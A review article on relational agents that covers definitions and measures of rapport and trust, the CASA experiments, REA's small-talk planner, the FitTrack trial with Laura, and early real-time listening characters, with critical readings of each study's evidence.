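# Relational AI agents: reading social cues, building rapport and trust, and sustaining long-term relationships

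## What relationship, rapport and trust mean, and how they are measured

A relational agent is a computer agent designed to build and maintain a long-term social and emotional relationship with its user. It may be an animated figure on a screen, a robot, a voice or a text chatbot. Timothy Bickmore and colleagues at the MIT Media Laboratory introduced the term in the early 2000s, while building animated characters that chatted with people about houses for sale and, later, about exercise. The most common form today is the companion chatbot, which people use as a friend, partner or confidant.

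A relational agent differs from a pleasant one-off chatbot in that it maintains a relationship over time. A customer-service bot can be polite and even funny, and still start from nothing the next morning. Bickmore (2002), in *When Etiquette Really Matters*, says a relational agent has to remember past history and manage expectations about the future. Users who like an agent in the first session may not like it after many more. Bickmore and Picard, in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, give the cautionary example of Clippit, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office. They reason that it must have done well in short tests, since Microsoft shipped it. Yet many users came to loathe it because it interrupted them, offered useless advice and ignored every sign of annoyance.

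### Relationship and rapport

Bickmore and Picard use the social psychologist Harold Kelley's definition of a relationship, in which two parties are interdependent, so that a change in the state of one produces a change in the state of the other. The relationship is the pattern of interaction between them, and that pattern must be partly particular to them, so a customer and a cashier who follow the usual script do not have much of a relationship. The definition does not mention feelings, so a program can meet it without having any, provided that what the user does changes what the program later does. By this definition, someone who grows fond of a program that behaves the same way towards everybody is attached to it but hardly has a relationship with it.

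The standard account of how relationships deepen is social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973. People tell each other personal things (self-disclosure), and as they grow closer, the topics become broader and more intimate. Disclosure usually has to be mutual. Zhao, Papangelis and Cassell, in *Towards a Dyadic Computational Model of Rapport Management for Human-Virtual Agent Interaction*, observed this among teenagers who tutored each other in algebra. Strangers began with minor embarrassments, such as how badly they had done on the pre-test. When the partner admitted an equally minor failing, the two smiled and looked at each other more, then moved on to more serious admissions, such as having failed to keep pets alive.

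Rapport is narrower than a relationship. It is the sense of being in harmony with a conversation partner, and it exists only while people interact. *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990) divides it into mutual attention, positivity and coordination. Its examples show that these do not always occur together. Teenage boys squaring up to each other pay close attention but show no warmth. Old friends in a heated argument are well coordinated but not at all positive, and people in a busy crosswalk coordinate their steps without taking any interest in one another.

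Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal hypothesized that the relative importance of attention, positivity and coordination changes as people get to know each other. In their account, attention matters throughout, while positivity matters most at the start, when people are still sizing each other up and politeness is the norm. Later, friends no longer need constant pleasantness, but they expect conversation to run smoothly, so an awkward pause matters more. Later writers often cite this hypothesis as a finding, although almost all the studies that Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal reviewed had observed first meetings.

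They also noted that a person can display warmth and interest without feeling either, and the other person may still feel rapport. Coordination is harder to fake because it depends on being able to take the other's perspective. This suggests that making a good first impression is easier for a machine than coordinating with a person.

Zhao, Papangelis and Cassell kept attention and coordination but replaced positivity with "face management", which means protecting or boosting someone's wish for approval. They had found positivity hard to code separately in their recordings, partly because teenagers who were friends insulted each other cheerfully. In the group's earlier work, rudeness was associated with more learning among friends but less among strangers.

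### Trust, and when it is warranted

A person can like someone without relying on them for anything, whereas trust involves risk. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adapts a definition from sociology in which a user trusts a system when they believe it will act in their interest and they accept being vulnerable to what it does. Telling a chatbot about an unwanted pregnancy can therefore show trust, but chatting about the weather cannot, because nothing is at stake. Social psychologists define trust more warmly, as the expectation that a partner will care for one and respond to one's needs. Both definitions matter for relational agents, so trust here means either a user's willingness to rely on an agent or the belief that it is dependable and will respond to the user's needs.

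Trust also needs an object, the particular thing the user expects the system to uphold, which Jacovi and colleagues call the contract. Someone may trust a companion to reply kindly late at night but not trust it with the dose of a medicine. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) separates competence trust, the belief that an assistant has the skills for the job, from alignment trust, the belief that the assistant or its developer has the right motives. The developer's motives matter because a company can change what an agent recommends, or what happens to its transcripts, without changing the agent's manner.

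Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. Their test is a thought experiment that researchers can often carry out: weaken the system's ability to keep the contract and see whether the user's trust falls. If it does not, the trust rested on something else, perhaps a pleasant voice. For a relational agent, warranted trust has to match both how reliable the agent is and whose interests it serves. Techniques that deepen a relationship do not guarantee that the agent is reliable or that it serves the user's interests. Bickmore and Picard describe a 1998 experiment by Youngme Moon in which a computer that gradually disclosed information about itself drew more intimate disclosures from people and also made them more likely to buy a product from it.

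### Social cues

A social cue is an observable signal, such as a word, a tone or a glance, from which people infer feelings, intentions or relationships. Cues differ first by channel:

- **Words** include forms of address, politeness and references to a shared past. According to Bickmore and Picard, talk of a shared past and future and of mutual knowledge is the cue people use most reliably to tell acquaintances from strangers.
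- **Voice** covers pitch, loudness and speech rate.
- **Face and body** cover gaze, smiles, nods, posture and distance.
- **Timing** covers pauses, overlapping speech and the placing of backchannels, the nods and "mm-hms" that show listening without taking the turn.

A text chatbot receives the words and a little of the timing.

Few cues have a fixed meaning. Eye contact is friendly between people working together but can be aggressive between rivals, and a smile may express warmth or anxiety. Meaning can also depend on how cues combine. *Socially-Aware Virtual Agents* (Zhao, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which viewers read dislike into a frown together with a tense face, though neither signal conveyed it alone. The setting also changes the strength of a cue. In Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's review, smiling, nodding and leaning forward went with clearly more favourable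 impressions in ordinary encounters, but only slightly more favourable ones when the partner was a doctor, nurse or counsellor. Weaker study designs may explain part of that gap, but it is still a reason to doubt that a virtual health coach can rely on smiles and nods.

Cues also differ in whether they are aimed at the agent or pass between other people, like the look one family member gives another when a third starts a familiar story. Agents used outside the laboratory cannot avoid these third-party cues. Sakuramoto, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI*, recorded customers in a Japanese drugstore who stopped to talk to a small robot operated by a hidden person. Of the 62 sessions they analysed, 34 involved two or three customers. They had already excluded all groups of four or more because people in large groups kept talking among themselves.

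An agent also cannot measure a group's rapport simply by adding up the rapport between its pairs. In *Validation of a Multi-level Self-Report Rapport Scale*, Reverdy, Silem and Cassell (2026) had 30 groups of four strangers plan events and trips together, then asked each person to rate their rapport with every other member and with the group as a whole. A person's best and worst pair ratings each independently predicted their rating of the group, so one bad pairing may lower a person's rating of the whole group.

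### What the instruments record and what they miss

The oldest instrument in the field, the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI) of 1989, comes from psychotherapy. It measures the working alliance, which is the bond between helper and client together with their agreement on goals and tasks. The alliance correlates with outcomes across many kinds of therapy. Clients rate 36 statements, twelve each for bond, task and goal, on a seven-point scale. Bickmore and Picard adapted the WAI for a month-long trial of an animated exercise coach named Laura. One bond item became "My relationship with Laura is very important to me," and a goal item was "Laura perceives accurately what my goals are." They added "at least in the best way she can" to the item about mutual understanding, so that people who knew a computer does not really understand could answer honestly.

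The bond scale measures liking and trust together, so a high score cannot show which of them an agent has earned. The three scales also overlap. *Structural and Convergent Properties of Structured Assessment of Protective Factors (SAPROF) Ratings* reports correlations of .70 to .86 between them (1 would mean they were interchangeable) among 317 men in treatment. However, *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* cites statistical support for three distinct scales in the revised short form.

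In *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches*, Barger (2025) gave 52 graduate students one hour of coaching each. Professional human coaches led all the sessions, but half the students saw an avatar and believed their coach was an AI. This is called a Wizard of Oz study because a hidden person operates a system that seems automatic. On a 12-item form with a maximum score of 84, the supposed AI averaged 72.7 and the openly human coach 74.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two may still differ, because the sample was about half the size needed to detect a medium-sized difference reliably. Students gave nearly nine tenths of the maximum score to a coach they had known for an hour, which leaves little room for scores to rise as a relationship grows. Barger also cites research suggesting that WAI scores stay fairly stable over a coaching relationship and partly reflect the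 client's general ability to form satisfying relationships.

Rapport questionnaires focus more closely on the conversation itself, but they vary in what they cover. *Exploring Anthropomorphism in Conversational Agents for Environmental Sustainability* (2025) prints a common set of eleven statements, worded for an agent called Washy. Nearly all concern warmth or distance ("Washy was warm and caring"), and none concerns timing. If Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal were right, such a form suits a first meeting but measures rapport less well in later ones. The newer Connection-Coordination Rapport scale does better because it also covers coordination. *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026) uses a version with twelve items for connection and six for coordination.

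Researchers have had trouble recovering the three components from people's answers. In data on human-robot conversations, attention and coordination merge into a single factor, a cluster of items that rise and fall together. Reverdy and colleagues translated three items for each component from an older 18-item scale into French, and all nine formed one factor. They also found that, across 180 pairs, the two partners' ratings of their rapport had a correlation of only .11, too small to distinguish from zero. A questionnaire therefore records one person's impression, and when the other partner is a machine, only the human can answer it.

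Trust scales also differ in what they measure. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used one scale with questions such as "What percent of the time was the robot reliable" and another with statements such as "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". A user could rate the robot as reliable and still feel uneasy about how it moved. Neither item covers whose interests the machine serves, which is central for a confidant but matters little for a factory robot.

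People fill in all these forms after the event, when first and last impressions weigh most. Zhao, Sinha and colleagues used outside observers to track rapport as it changed. They filmed 12 pairs of teenagers in five weekly hour-long tutoring sessions and cut the recordings into 30-second clips. Three untrained raters scored every clip for rapport from 1 to 7. They saw the clips in random order so that they would judge the rapport in each clip rather than the change since the previous one.

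In the drugstore study, three trained annotators agreed closely with one another, reaching a reliability of .85 for their averaged scores. However, Reverdy and colleagues cite earlier studies in which observers' ratings matched participants' own reports poorly. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal had predicted a similar mismatch, because an observer who does not know a pair's history will keep looking for friendliness long after the pair has stopped needing it. Software that learns to estimate rapport from such ratings will repeat the observers' errors.

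Some measures use people's behaviour instead of their opinions. Researchers have measured how personal people's disclosures are and how much of the time they look at the agent. *Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Health Coaches in Virtual Reality (VR)* (Lim, 2025) used looking time to measure attention over six coaching sessions. Bickmore and Picard built a measure into the last conversation with Laura, in which users could choose between a plain "Bye" and a farewell that said they would miss her.

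But people can behave the same way for different reasons. Barger describes a study of clinical interviews in which people disclosed more when they thought a virtual interviewer was automatic than when they thought a person was operating it. They also felt less judged, so disclosure to a machine may reflect the absence of an audience more than closeness. Return visits are an ambiguous measure of a lasting relationship because people also return out of habit, or because the agent is useful or new. Studies can also give people a reason to return. Lim's participants, for example, received $40 for completing all six sessions. Conversation length has the same weakness, and Sakuramoto and colleagues consider it often insufficient for judging conversations that have no task to complete.

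No single instrument measures all of relationship, rapport and trust. The most convincing evidence of a relationship would combine a user's own report with behaviour that requires the user to give something up, repeated over weeks. Even that would not show whether the user's trust was warranted.

### The loop a relational agent must run

These definitions imply a cycle of five steps: perceive, infer the state of the relationship, choose a move, perform it, and remember it. In the algebra recordings, for example, one teenager admits to being terrible at negative numbers. An agent in the partner's place would have to register the words and the embarrassed tone, and infer that the two are still near-strangers who share only minor embarrassments. It could then choose to respond with an equally personal admission, and deliver it with a smile and without a long pause. It would also have to store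 the exchange so that it could ask next week how the negative numbers were going.

The model by Zhao, Papangelis and Cassell covers the middle of this cycle in detail. After each turn it updates an estimate of both parties' states, including what each believes about the other, and uses it to select a conversational strategy and then an action. Inference matters because the same words can have opposite effects. Between friends, calling a partner a "silly goose" over a backwards digit counted as building rapport, while sudden politeness can come across as cold.

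Whether every step is necessary can be tested by removing one, keeping the others, and seeing whether users notice after a month. Bickmore and Picard accepted that an agent might reach a desired level of trust by producing the right behaviour at the right time, with no explicit model of the relationship, although they expected generality and adaptability to require one. Jonathan Gratch's group built listening characters that coordinate their movements with the speaker's but represent no social goals, and users became more engaged.

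## 1994–2010: planned small talk and the first month-long relationships

The first relational agents perceived very little of the people they talked to, but their designers had reason to expect people to respond socially. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their students at Stanford University found that people apply social rules to ordinary desktop computers. This finding is called "computers are social actors" (CASA) or, after a 1996 book by Reeves and Nass, the media equation.

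### Do people treat computers as people?

Nass and Reeves took established findings from social psychology and repeated the experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. Their best-known result, from 1994, concerns politeness. People tend to be kinder about an interviewer's performance when the interviewer asks them about it than when somebody else does.

Heyselaar (2023) describes the computer version in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. A computer presented students with 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and praised its own teaching while marking the test. The students then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. The program had no face or voice and called itself "this computer". Even so, the ten students who answered on the computer that had taught them gave it an average score of 5.6, compared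 with 4.5 from the ten who used the other one.

Bickmore and Picard list several results from other experiments that used the same method. People preferred computers that flattered them, computers that matched their own personality, and computers that praised other computers rather than themselves. People also cooperated more with a computer after the experimenters told them it was on their team.

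Reeves and Nass argued that the brain evolved to react automatically to social cues, whatever produces them, because only living things behaved socially for almost all of human history. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992), a talk on the early experiments, still called this reaction anthropomorphism. Nass and Reeves later dropped the label because it implies a conscious belief that a thing has human qualities, and their participants denied that computers deserved social treatment. Reeves and Nass also claimed that the reaction persists with experience, as an automatic reaction should.

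In 2003 Nicole Shechtman and Leonard Horowitz made the direct comparison between a computer and a person that the Stanford recipe had left out. All participants discussed a desert-survival puzzle by text chat with a computer program, but half believed a person was typing the replies. That half wrote more, spent longer on the discussion and used over four times as much relational language, meaning talk that maintains the relationship rather than addressing the puzzle, as the other half.

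Bickmore and Picard replied that the program had given people very little to respond to. It showed no social cues beyond its text, and it apparently used hardly any relational language and did not follow up on what users said. They therefore thought the experiment could not show whether people would bond with an agent built to be relational. That is a fair defence of their own project, but it weakens the theory they were drawing on. An automatic reaction to cues should not depend on belief, yet both groups dealt with the same kind of program, so the difference between them came from what people believed about their partner.

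Heyselaar, at Radboud University, was the first to repeat the politeness experiment directly, using the original scripts and 132 people. The average score was 5.7 in both conditions. A sample of that size would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the original, but it could have missed a small one. Heyselaar also points out that people now assume computers share data over the internet, so her participants may have been polite on both machines. She did not repeat the studies on flattery or teams.

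Her own explanation is the novelty effect, in which people rate a technology more highly while it is new. She notes that similar experiments succeeded with a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but failed with a text chatbot in 2003 and with robots in 2021. This pattern suggests she may be right, but only if robots were still novel in 2016 and familiar by 2021.

Later work is divided. *One size fits all?* found that people treated robots less considerately than humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026), the results on people's unreflective feelings of control when instructing a computer fit the media equation. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the effect should still apply to language models, because they are new and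 give richer social cues than a desktop computer could.

On this evidence, people can respond socially to a machine, but not always, and less than they would to a person. The evidence gives little indication of how long the response lasts. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the original experiments typically involved a single interaction with a computer that followed fixed rules.

### How REA planned its small talk

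REA, short for Real Estate Agent, was a life-size animated woman on a projection screen who interviewed people about the home they wanted and showed them virtual properties. Justine Cassell, Bickmore and their colleagues chose this job because human estate agents make so much purposeful small talk. *Negotiated Collusion* (Cassell and Bickmore, 2003) quotes a conversation in which an estate agent notices that two clients share a surname and asks whether they are married. Within a minute she has congratulated them on their wedding, learned that they are expecting a baby in May, and worked out when they will need the house.

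According to Bickmore and Picard, REA was the first system to keep an explicit model of its relationship with the user, update it during the conversation and use it to plan what to say next. The model had three variables, each running from 0 (strangers) to 1:

- Depth of familiarity stood for how personal the conversation had become. The designers gave every topic a minimum and a maximum invasiveness, low for the weather and high for money. Depth was the highest minimum among the topics raised so far, divided by the highest maximum among all the topics REA could raise.
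- Breadth of familiarity was the number of topics already covered, divided by the number available.
- Solidarity stood for like-mindedness. Ideally the system would have compared the user's values and beliefs with the agent's, but it had no access to them. It used the number of conversational moves REA had made, divided by the number in its repertoire.

The planner used these variables to estimate how threatening a remark would be. The idea comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory, in which a request can threaten someone's "face", their wish to be esteemed and to be left alone. In that theory, the threat depends on the difference in power and the social distance between the speakers, and on how much the request demands. Cassell and Bickmore added two further sources of threat. One is a topic too personal for the current relationship, as when a stranger in the street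 asks how much money you have in the bank. The other is a remark that abruptly changes the subject, as when you are describing an alarming person on the subway and a colleague asks whether you want coffee.

REA's threat score added up three parts, each multiplied by an adjustable weight:

1. The amount by which the topic's minimum invasiveness exceeded the current depth, or zero if it did not.
2. A fixed penalty for telling a story, asking a question or making a statement, which applied only until solidarity reached a set threshold.
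3. One minus the remark's coherence with the current topic, where coherence was 1 if the two had any subject in common and 0 if they had none.

Breadth was nominally an input to the score, but none of the three parts used it.

To choose a remark, the planner represented every possible move as a node in a network, each with a level of energy. Unmet task goals, such as finding out the user's price range, sent energy to the questions that would meet them, and more important goals sent more. Threatening moves lost energy. A question that was still too personal passed energy to remarks that would deepen familiarity, and a question on a distant topic passed it to remarks that would lead to that topic. Subjects that anyone in front of the screen would know about, such as the weather or the laboratory, received extra energy, so conversations tended to open with them. The planner then chose the remark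 with the most energy, if it exceeded a threshold and made sense at that point. For example, REA could not ask what someone was studying before finding out that they were a student. If nothing qualified, the planner lowered the threshold and updated the network again.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produced small talk. Suppose REA has talked only about Boston and its weather, with a minimum invasiveness of 0.1, and the most invasive topic available scores 1, so depth is 0.1. REA has made 7 of its 40 moves, so solidarity is 0.175, just under a threshold of 0.2. Below the threshold, a question carries a penalty of 0.3 and a statement carries one of 0.1. All the weights are 1. The planner is comparing a question about the user's budget (minimum invasiveness 0.6) with a remark that housing in Boston has become expensive (0.4).

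| Part of the threat score | Budget question now | Remark about prices now | Budget question after the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too personal | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Type of utterance | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Off topic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If the budget question receives 1.5 units of energy from the task goals and passes 0.6 to the remark, the question stands at 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3 and the remark at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so REA makes the remark. The remark raises familiarity to 0.4, brings solidarity to the threshold (8 moves out of 40) and introduces money as a topic. The question now stands at 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, and REA asks it.

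*Relational Agents* (Bickmore and Cassell, 2001) reproduces an actual dialogue in which REA begins by complaining about the microphone and apologising for its synthetic voice. It asks about location, bedrooms and bathrooms, remarks that Boston is more expensive than it used to be, then asks, "Anyway, what can you afford?" When the designers reduced the weight on closeness, REA asked about the budget in its second question. When they reduced the weight on task goals, it rambled at length before getting down to business.

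All three variables, however, depended on what REA had said. Cameras and a microphone helped the system manage turn-taking, but after many small-talk remarks the software ignored what the user said and registered only that the user had answered. In the model, a user who grunted at every remark became as close to REA as one who chatted happily. Cassell and Bickmore defended this by arguing that timing also matters more than content in much human small talk. That may be true of remarks about the weather, but the experiment showed that some people dislike REA's small talk, and a planner that cannot detect this will continue anyway.

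### Small talk won over the extroverts

Cassell and Bickmore tested REA on 31 people, most of them students, who played apartment hunters in the Boston area. In this Wizard of Oz study, the operator ran scripts matching the planner's output so that the results would not depend on speech recognition. The experiment therefore tested the small talk, not the system's ability to adapt. REA made small talk with one group and kept to business with the other. Both groups saw an apartment at twice their stated budget, then one at 50% over budget with a negotiable price. Afterwards they filled in a trust questionnaire and said how much they would pay for the second apartment.

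Without small talk, extroverts trusted REA less than introverts did. Small talk raised extroverts' trust to about the same level and made essentially no difference to introverts. The two groups differed more sharply in satisfaction, with extroverts more satisfied when REA made small talk and introverts more satisfied when it kept to business. Introverts also felt that REA knew them better without small talk. One man said his wife would happily have heard about REA's life and dog, but he wanted to shop and leave.

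Across the whole group, the only clear benefit of small talk was that people found REA more knowledgeable and better informed. Small talk had no significant effect on the price they offered, though Cassell and Bickmore had expected one. They suggest that trust in an agent may affect whether clients think a price is fair more than how much they will pay.

The evidence for the personality effect is thin. The researchers split 31 people by both condition and personality, leaving only a handful in each group, and ran the same analysis on many other ratings. In Bickmore and Cassell's first report, on 18 people, small talk clearly engaged users who took the initiative in conversation and put off those who did not, but in the later report on 31, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Small talk also made the conversation longer, at 48 turns compared with 36 without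 it, so some of what extroverts enjoyed may have been the extra talk.

### FitTrack: a month with Laura

REA's users met the agent only once. Commercial toys of the same period had already suggested that people could form longer attachments, even without conversation. Bickmore and Picard cite a study of an online forum for owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, in which 28% of participants reported an emotional connection to the robot and 26% regarded it as a companion or family member. But forum members are keener than most owners, and nobody had compared AIBO with a version that lacked its endearing features.

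The FitTrack trial made that kind of comparison. Bickmore and Picard recruited 101 people who wanted to exercise more and asked them to use a program at home every day for 30 days. All of them recorded their activity, wore a pedometer, saw charts of their progress and could read pages about walking for exercise. One group, the controls, received nothing else. The other two also had a daily conversation of about ten minutes with Laura, the animated coach. For one of these groups Laura was relational. For the other, Bickmore and Picard removed or reduced eight behaviours:

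- social dialogue, such as questions about school, which went from daily to none;
- talk about the relationship itself, which went from frequent to minimal;
- forms of address, which became those for a stranger instead of a friend;
- politeness, which became that of a distant acquaintance instead of a close one;
- exchanges of empathy, which went from daily to none;
- humour, which went from frequent to none;
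- continuity behaviours, such as talk about the time spent apart, which went from daily to none;
- nonverbal immediacy, the gestures, nods and closeness to the camera that convey warmth, which went from high to low.

The participants rated Laura on the adapted Working Alliance Inventory and several individual questions. Bickmore and Picard also counted how many of them chose the sentimental farewell in the last conversation.

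| Measure | Relational Laura | Task-only Laura | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond, day 7 (1–7) | 4.51 | 4.30 | .04 |
| Bond, day 27 (1–7) | 4.64 | 4.33 | .01 |
| Overall alliance, day 27 (1–7) | 4.90 | 4.77 | .12 |
| Liking for Laura, day 30 (1–7) | 5.21 | 4.61 | .02 |
| Sentimental farewell, day 30 | 69% | 35% | .004 |
| Days a week with over 30 minutes of activity, days 22–30 | 6.22 | 6.25 | .40 |

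People who had the relational Laura also had a stronger desire to keep working with her, both at the end of the month and two weeks later. Three of them pleaded with the experimenters to leave the system running. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they wanted to continue with FitTrack as a whole.

The evidence for these differences is weaker than it looks. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. With ordinary two-tailed tests, neither the day-7 difference in bond nor the difference in the wish to continue two weeks after the end would be significant. For the day-27 difference in bond, Bickmore and Picard report a t statistic of 2.26, but their published means and standard deviations, with about 30 people in each group, give only about 1.2, which would not be significant even in a one-tailed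 test. Their description of the analysis does not explain the discrepancy.

The farewell is the strongest result, because the difference is large and recalculating the test from the printed figures gives roughly the reported result. But a warm goodbye was easy to give, and after a month of friendly talk it may simply have seemed the right way to answer. Overall, the relational behaviours probably made people somewhat fonder of Laura. Bickmore and Picard changed all eight behaviours together, so the trial cannot show which of them mattered.

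Greater fondness for Laura did not lead to more exercise. All three groups became more active during the month and less active in the two weeks after it, when 63% of those who completed the study were at or below their starting level. The relational group's activity dropped most steeply. Many participants were already fairly active when they enrolled, so Bickmore and Picard ran a second analysis on the roughly 45 who were not. In the final week, those with either version of Laura were active for over 30 minutes on 5.66 days, against 3.36 for the controls. Having a coach may have helped inactive people, although Bickmore and Picard chose this subgroup only after the study had begun. They report no evidence that the friendlier coach helped more than the businesslike one.

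They suggest that a bond may not be enough without closer agreement on goals and tasks, the two parts of the alliance that did not differ between the versions. They also say the trial was too small and too short. All of these explanations are possible, but a later trial, also about a month long, had a similar result. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* describes this study by Creed and colleagues, in which people preferred a virtual coach that expressed emotion, but the coach did not change how much fruit they ate.

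### A bond without cue reading

FitTrack's technology was simpler than REA's because users chose each reply to Laura from an on-screen menu instead of speaking or typing. Bickmore and Picard had concluded from REA that speech recognition and language understanding could not yet support long social conversations. Even in the Wizard of Oz test, where a person interpreted what participants said, participants had felt that REA was not really listening because it had a fixed set of replies. Menus limited what users could say, so the writers could prepare a fitting response to each choice.

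Laura's sympathy worked in the same way. When Laura asked how the user was, someone who felt low chose the line "I'm not feeling so great", and the script supplied an apology and a follow-up question. The program did not detect the user's mood or infer anything about the state of the relationship. Its 30 dialogues followed a fixed course, which phased in the relational behaviours over the first seven conversations whether or not the user had warmed to Laura. This schedule reflected the view that the alliance between therapists and clients levels off after about seven sessions.

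FitTrack therefore had little of the relational loop beyond performance and some memory. It stored facts in a database for later scripts, so if a user said she liked exercising with a friend, Laura could bring it up on another day. If the difference in fondness is real, people can form a modest bond over a month with an agent that reads almost no social cues. Better cue reading might still produce a stronger bond, or one that does more good. Bickmore and Picard listed recognizing users' emotions as future work.

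### What made people stop or continue

The main complaint about Laura was repetition. Although the writers varied the scripts from day to day, most of the participants Bickmore and Picard interviewed found the conversations repetitive at some point in the month, and a few said this reduced their motivation to exercise. One was extremely motivated at first, when every response seemed new, but less so once she could predict what Laura would say. Another wished Laura would change her clothes sometimes.

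This is the novelty effect from the user's side, and it makes short studies of social machines hard to interpret. Heyselaar cites robot tutors that at first taught children better than ordinary lessons but had lost their advantage after three weeks. Some researchers therefore define long-term interaction as beginning when the novelty has worn off, rather than after a set time. *Engagement in Human-Agent Interaction*, a review that adopts this definition, found only four papers that explicitly studied long-term engagement. REA's designers had tried to reduce novelty by showing people a one-minute video of the character beforehand, but this is very unlikely to have removed it. FitTrack controlled for novelty better by including a task-only version of Laura. Both versions were equally new to their users, so the novelty of an animated coach cannot by itself explain why people preferred one of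 them.

Bickmore later joined Northeastern University, where his group set up a standing panel of people aged 55 and over who could talk to an animated exercise counsellor every day for as long as they liked. Over two years, 51 people held more than 10,000 conversations with it, and one participant stayed for 572 days. Bickmore, Schulman and Yin used the panel to test two ways of keeping people interested.

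The first was variety. Each of 24 participants spent some weeks or months talking to a counsellor that always used the same order of topics, the same wording in a given situation and the same background, and another period talking to one that varied all three at random. When the counsellor varied, people were more likely to turn up on a given day and to report a strong wish to continue. But they also took an estimated 848 fewer steps a day on average, although this gap shrank as the weeks passed.

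In the second experiment, the counsellor told half of the 26 participants stories about its own life. The other half heard the same stories, with the pronouns changed, about a friend of the counsellor's. Average ratings of the character's dishonesty were low in both groups, at 1.69 out of 5 after the first conversation, and did not differ significantly, although many researchers had felt uneasy about giving an animated character a human autobiography and had expected users to feel deceived. Participants who heard the first-person stories enjoyed them more and talked to the counsellor on more days. Once again, the group that used the program more walked less. Use and enjoyment declined over time in both groups, probably because the program had only a small stock of story fragments.

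The fiction may have been dishonest even though users did not mind it, but people who know that a character is invented may not think of its autobiography as a lie. The result on walking is a bigger problem for the approach. *Active Assistance Technology for Health-Related Behavior Change*, a review of such systems, also notes that engagement improved in this work while behaviour got worse. Repeated phrases may help people form a habit, or people may take an entertaining counsellor less seriously. Either way, how often people return to an agent is a poor measure of whether it works. In a two-month trial of FitTrack described in the same review, 21 older adults accepted the agent and became more active, but their loneliness did not fall significantly.

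Participants in the panel also earned a dollar for each day on which they completed a conversation, and the researchers contacted anyone who had missed five days. These conditions applied to both versions of the counsellor, so the comparisons between them still hold, but how long people stayed is weak evidence of how long they would have stayed without payment or prompting.

Bickmore's group explained its results with the investment model, which holds that people's commitment to a relationship grows with its rewards and with what they have already put into it, and shrinks with its drawbacks and the appeal of the alternatives. Variety and stories add to the rewards. The group suggested that breaking off a story at an exciting point could also add to what the user had invested, because the ending would come only in a later conversation. An earlier experiment by Bickmore and colleagues, with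 an agent that had to interrupt its users, illustrates the effect of drawbacks. Ruder interruptions got more compliance than polite ones at the time, so a short test would have favoured them, but they drove people away in the long run.

An agent can also ask people to come back. In a month-long study, an agent encouraged 20 people with schizophrenia to take their medication. It also reminded them to use the system every day and ended each conversation by asking them to commit to a time for the next one. They talked to it on about two thirds of the available days. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much these requests contributed.

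The clearest early sign that a social presence keeps people involved came from Autom, a robot weight-loss coach with a touch screen, a head, and eyes that followed the user. Cory Kidd and Cynthia Breazeal, who built it at MIT, gave 15 people the robot, 15 a touch-screen computer without the head, and 15 a paper log. They asked everyone to record what they ate for four weeks, with the option of two more. People kept going for an average of 50.6 days with the robot, 36.2 with the computer and 26.7 on paper. The robot's average exceeds six weeks, so some of its users must have continued past the planned end. Robot users also reported a stronger working alliance than computer users did. The groups were small, and a robot on the kitchen table may work partly as a reminder. But robot users kept up a tedious job for an average of seven weeks, well past the point at which the robot tutors had lost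 their advantage, though they could have stopped at any time.

Besides repetition, an agent's failure to acknowledge what users told it could make daily conversations feel pointless. In *Insights on Designing the MINT (Micro-Interventions for Navigating Tension) Chatbot System*, a much later study, researchers used their own stress-management chatbot for four weeks. They rarely questioned the exercises it offered, but they grew weary of logging their moods and reflections every day with little indication that the chatbot did anything with them. They wanted signs that it had registered what they told it more than they wanted a warmer chatbot, and thought that even a brief reference to an earlier conversation could have made a difference.

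## 2005–2018: reading gestures, voice and conversational moves in real time

Users could tell Laura how they felt only by choosing a line from a menu. From 2005, two laboratories built animated characters that detected users' movements and speech during the conversation. At the University of Southern California, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues built a listening character that responded to a speaker's voice and head movements but not to the words. At Carnegie Mellon University, Justine Cassell, who had earlier worked on REA, led a group whose agent estimated its rapport with the user and used that estimate to choose how to speak.

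### A listener that ignored the words

The Rapport Agent was a life-size head on a monitor that listened in silence while someone told it a story. As Gratch, Okhmatovskaia and colleagues, in *Virtual Rapport*, describe it, stereo cameras tracked the speaker's head and a microphone picked up pitch and loudness. From these signals the software detected:

- nods and shakes of the head;
- leaning left or right, which it inferred from the position of the head because the speaker sat in a fixed chair;
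- the direction of gaze;
- silent, normal or loud speech, and a wide or narrow range of pitch;
- backchannel opportunities, the moments when the sound of someone's speech invites a nod or an "mm-hm".

A version from 2005 used fixed rules to turn such signals into movements. The character nodded when the speaker's pitch dropped or voice grew louder, and shifted its posture or gaze when the speaker stumbled over a word. It also copied the speaker when they changed posture, looked away, nodded or shook their head. Because each signal always produced the same response, people felt they were talking to a robot.

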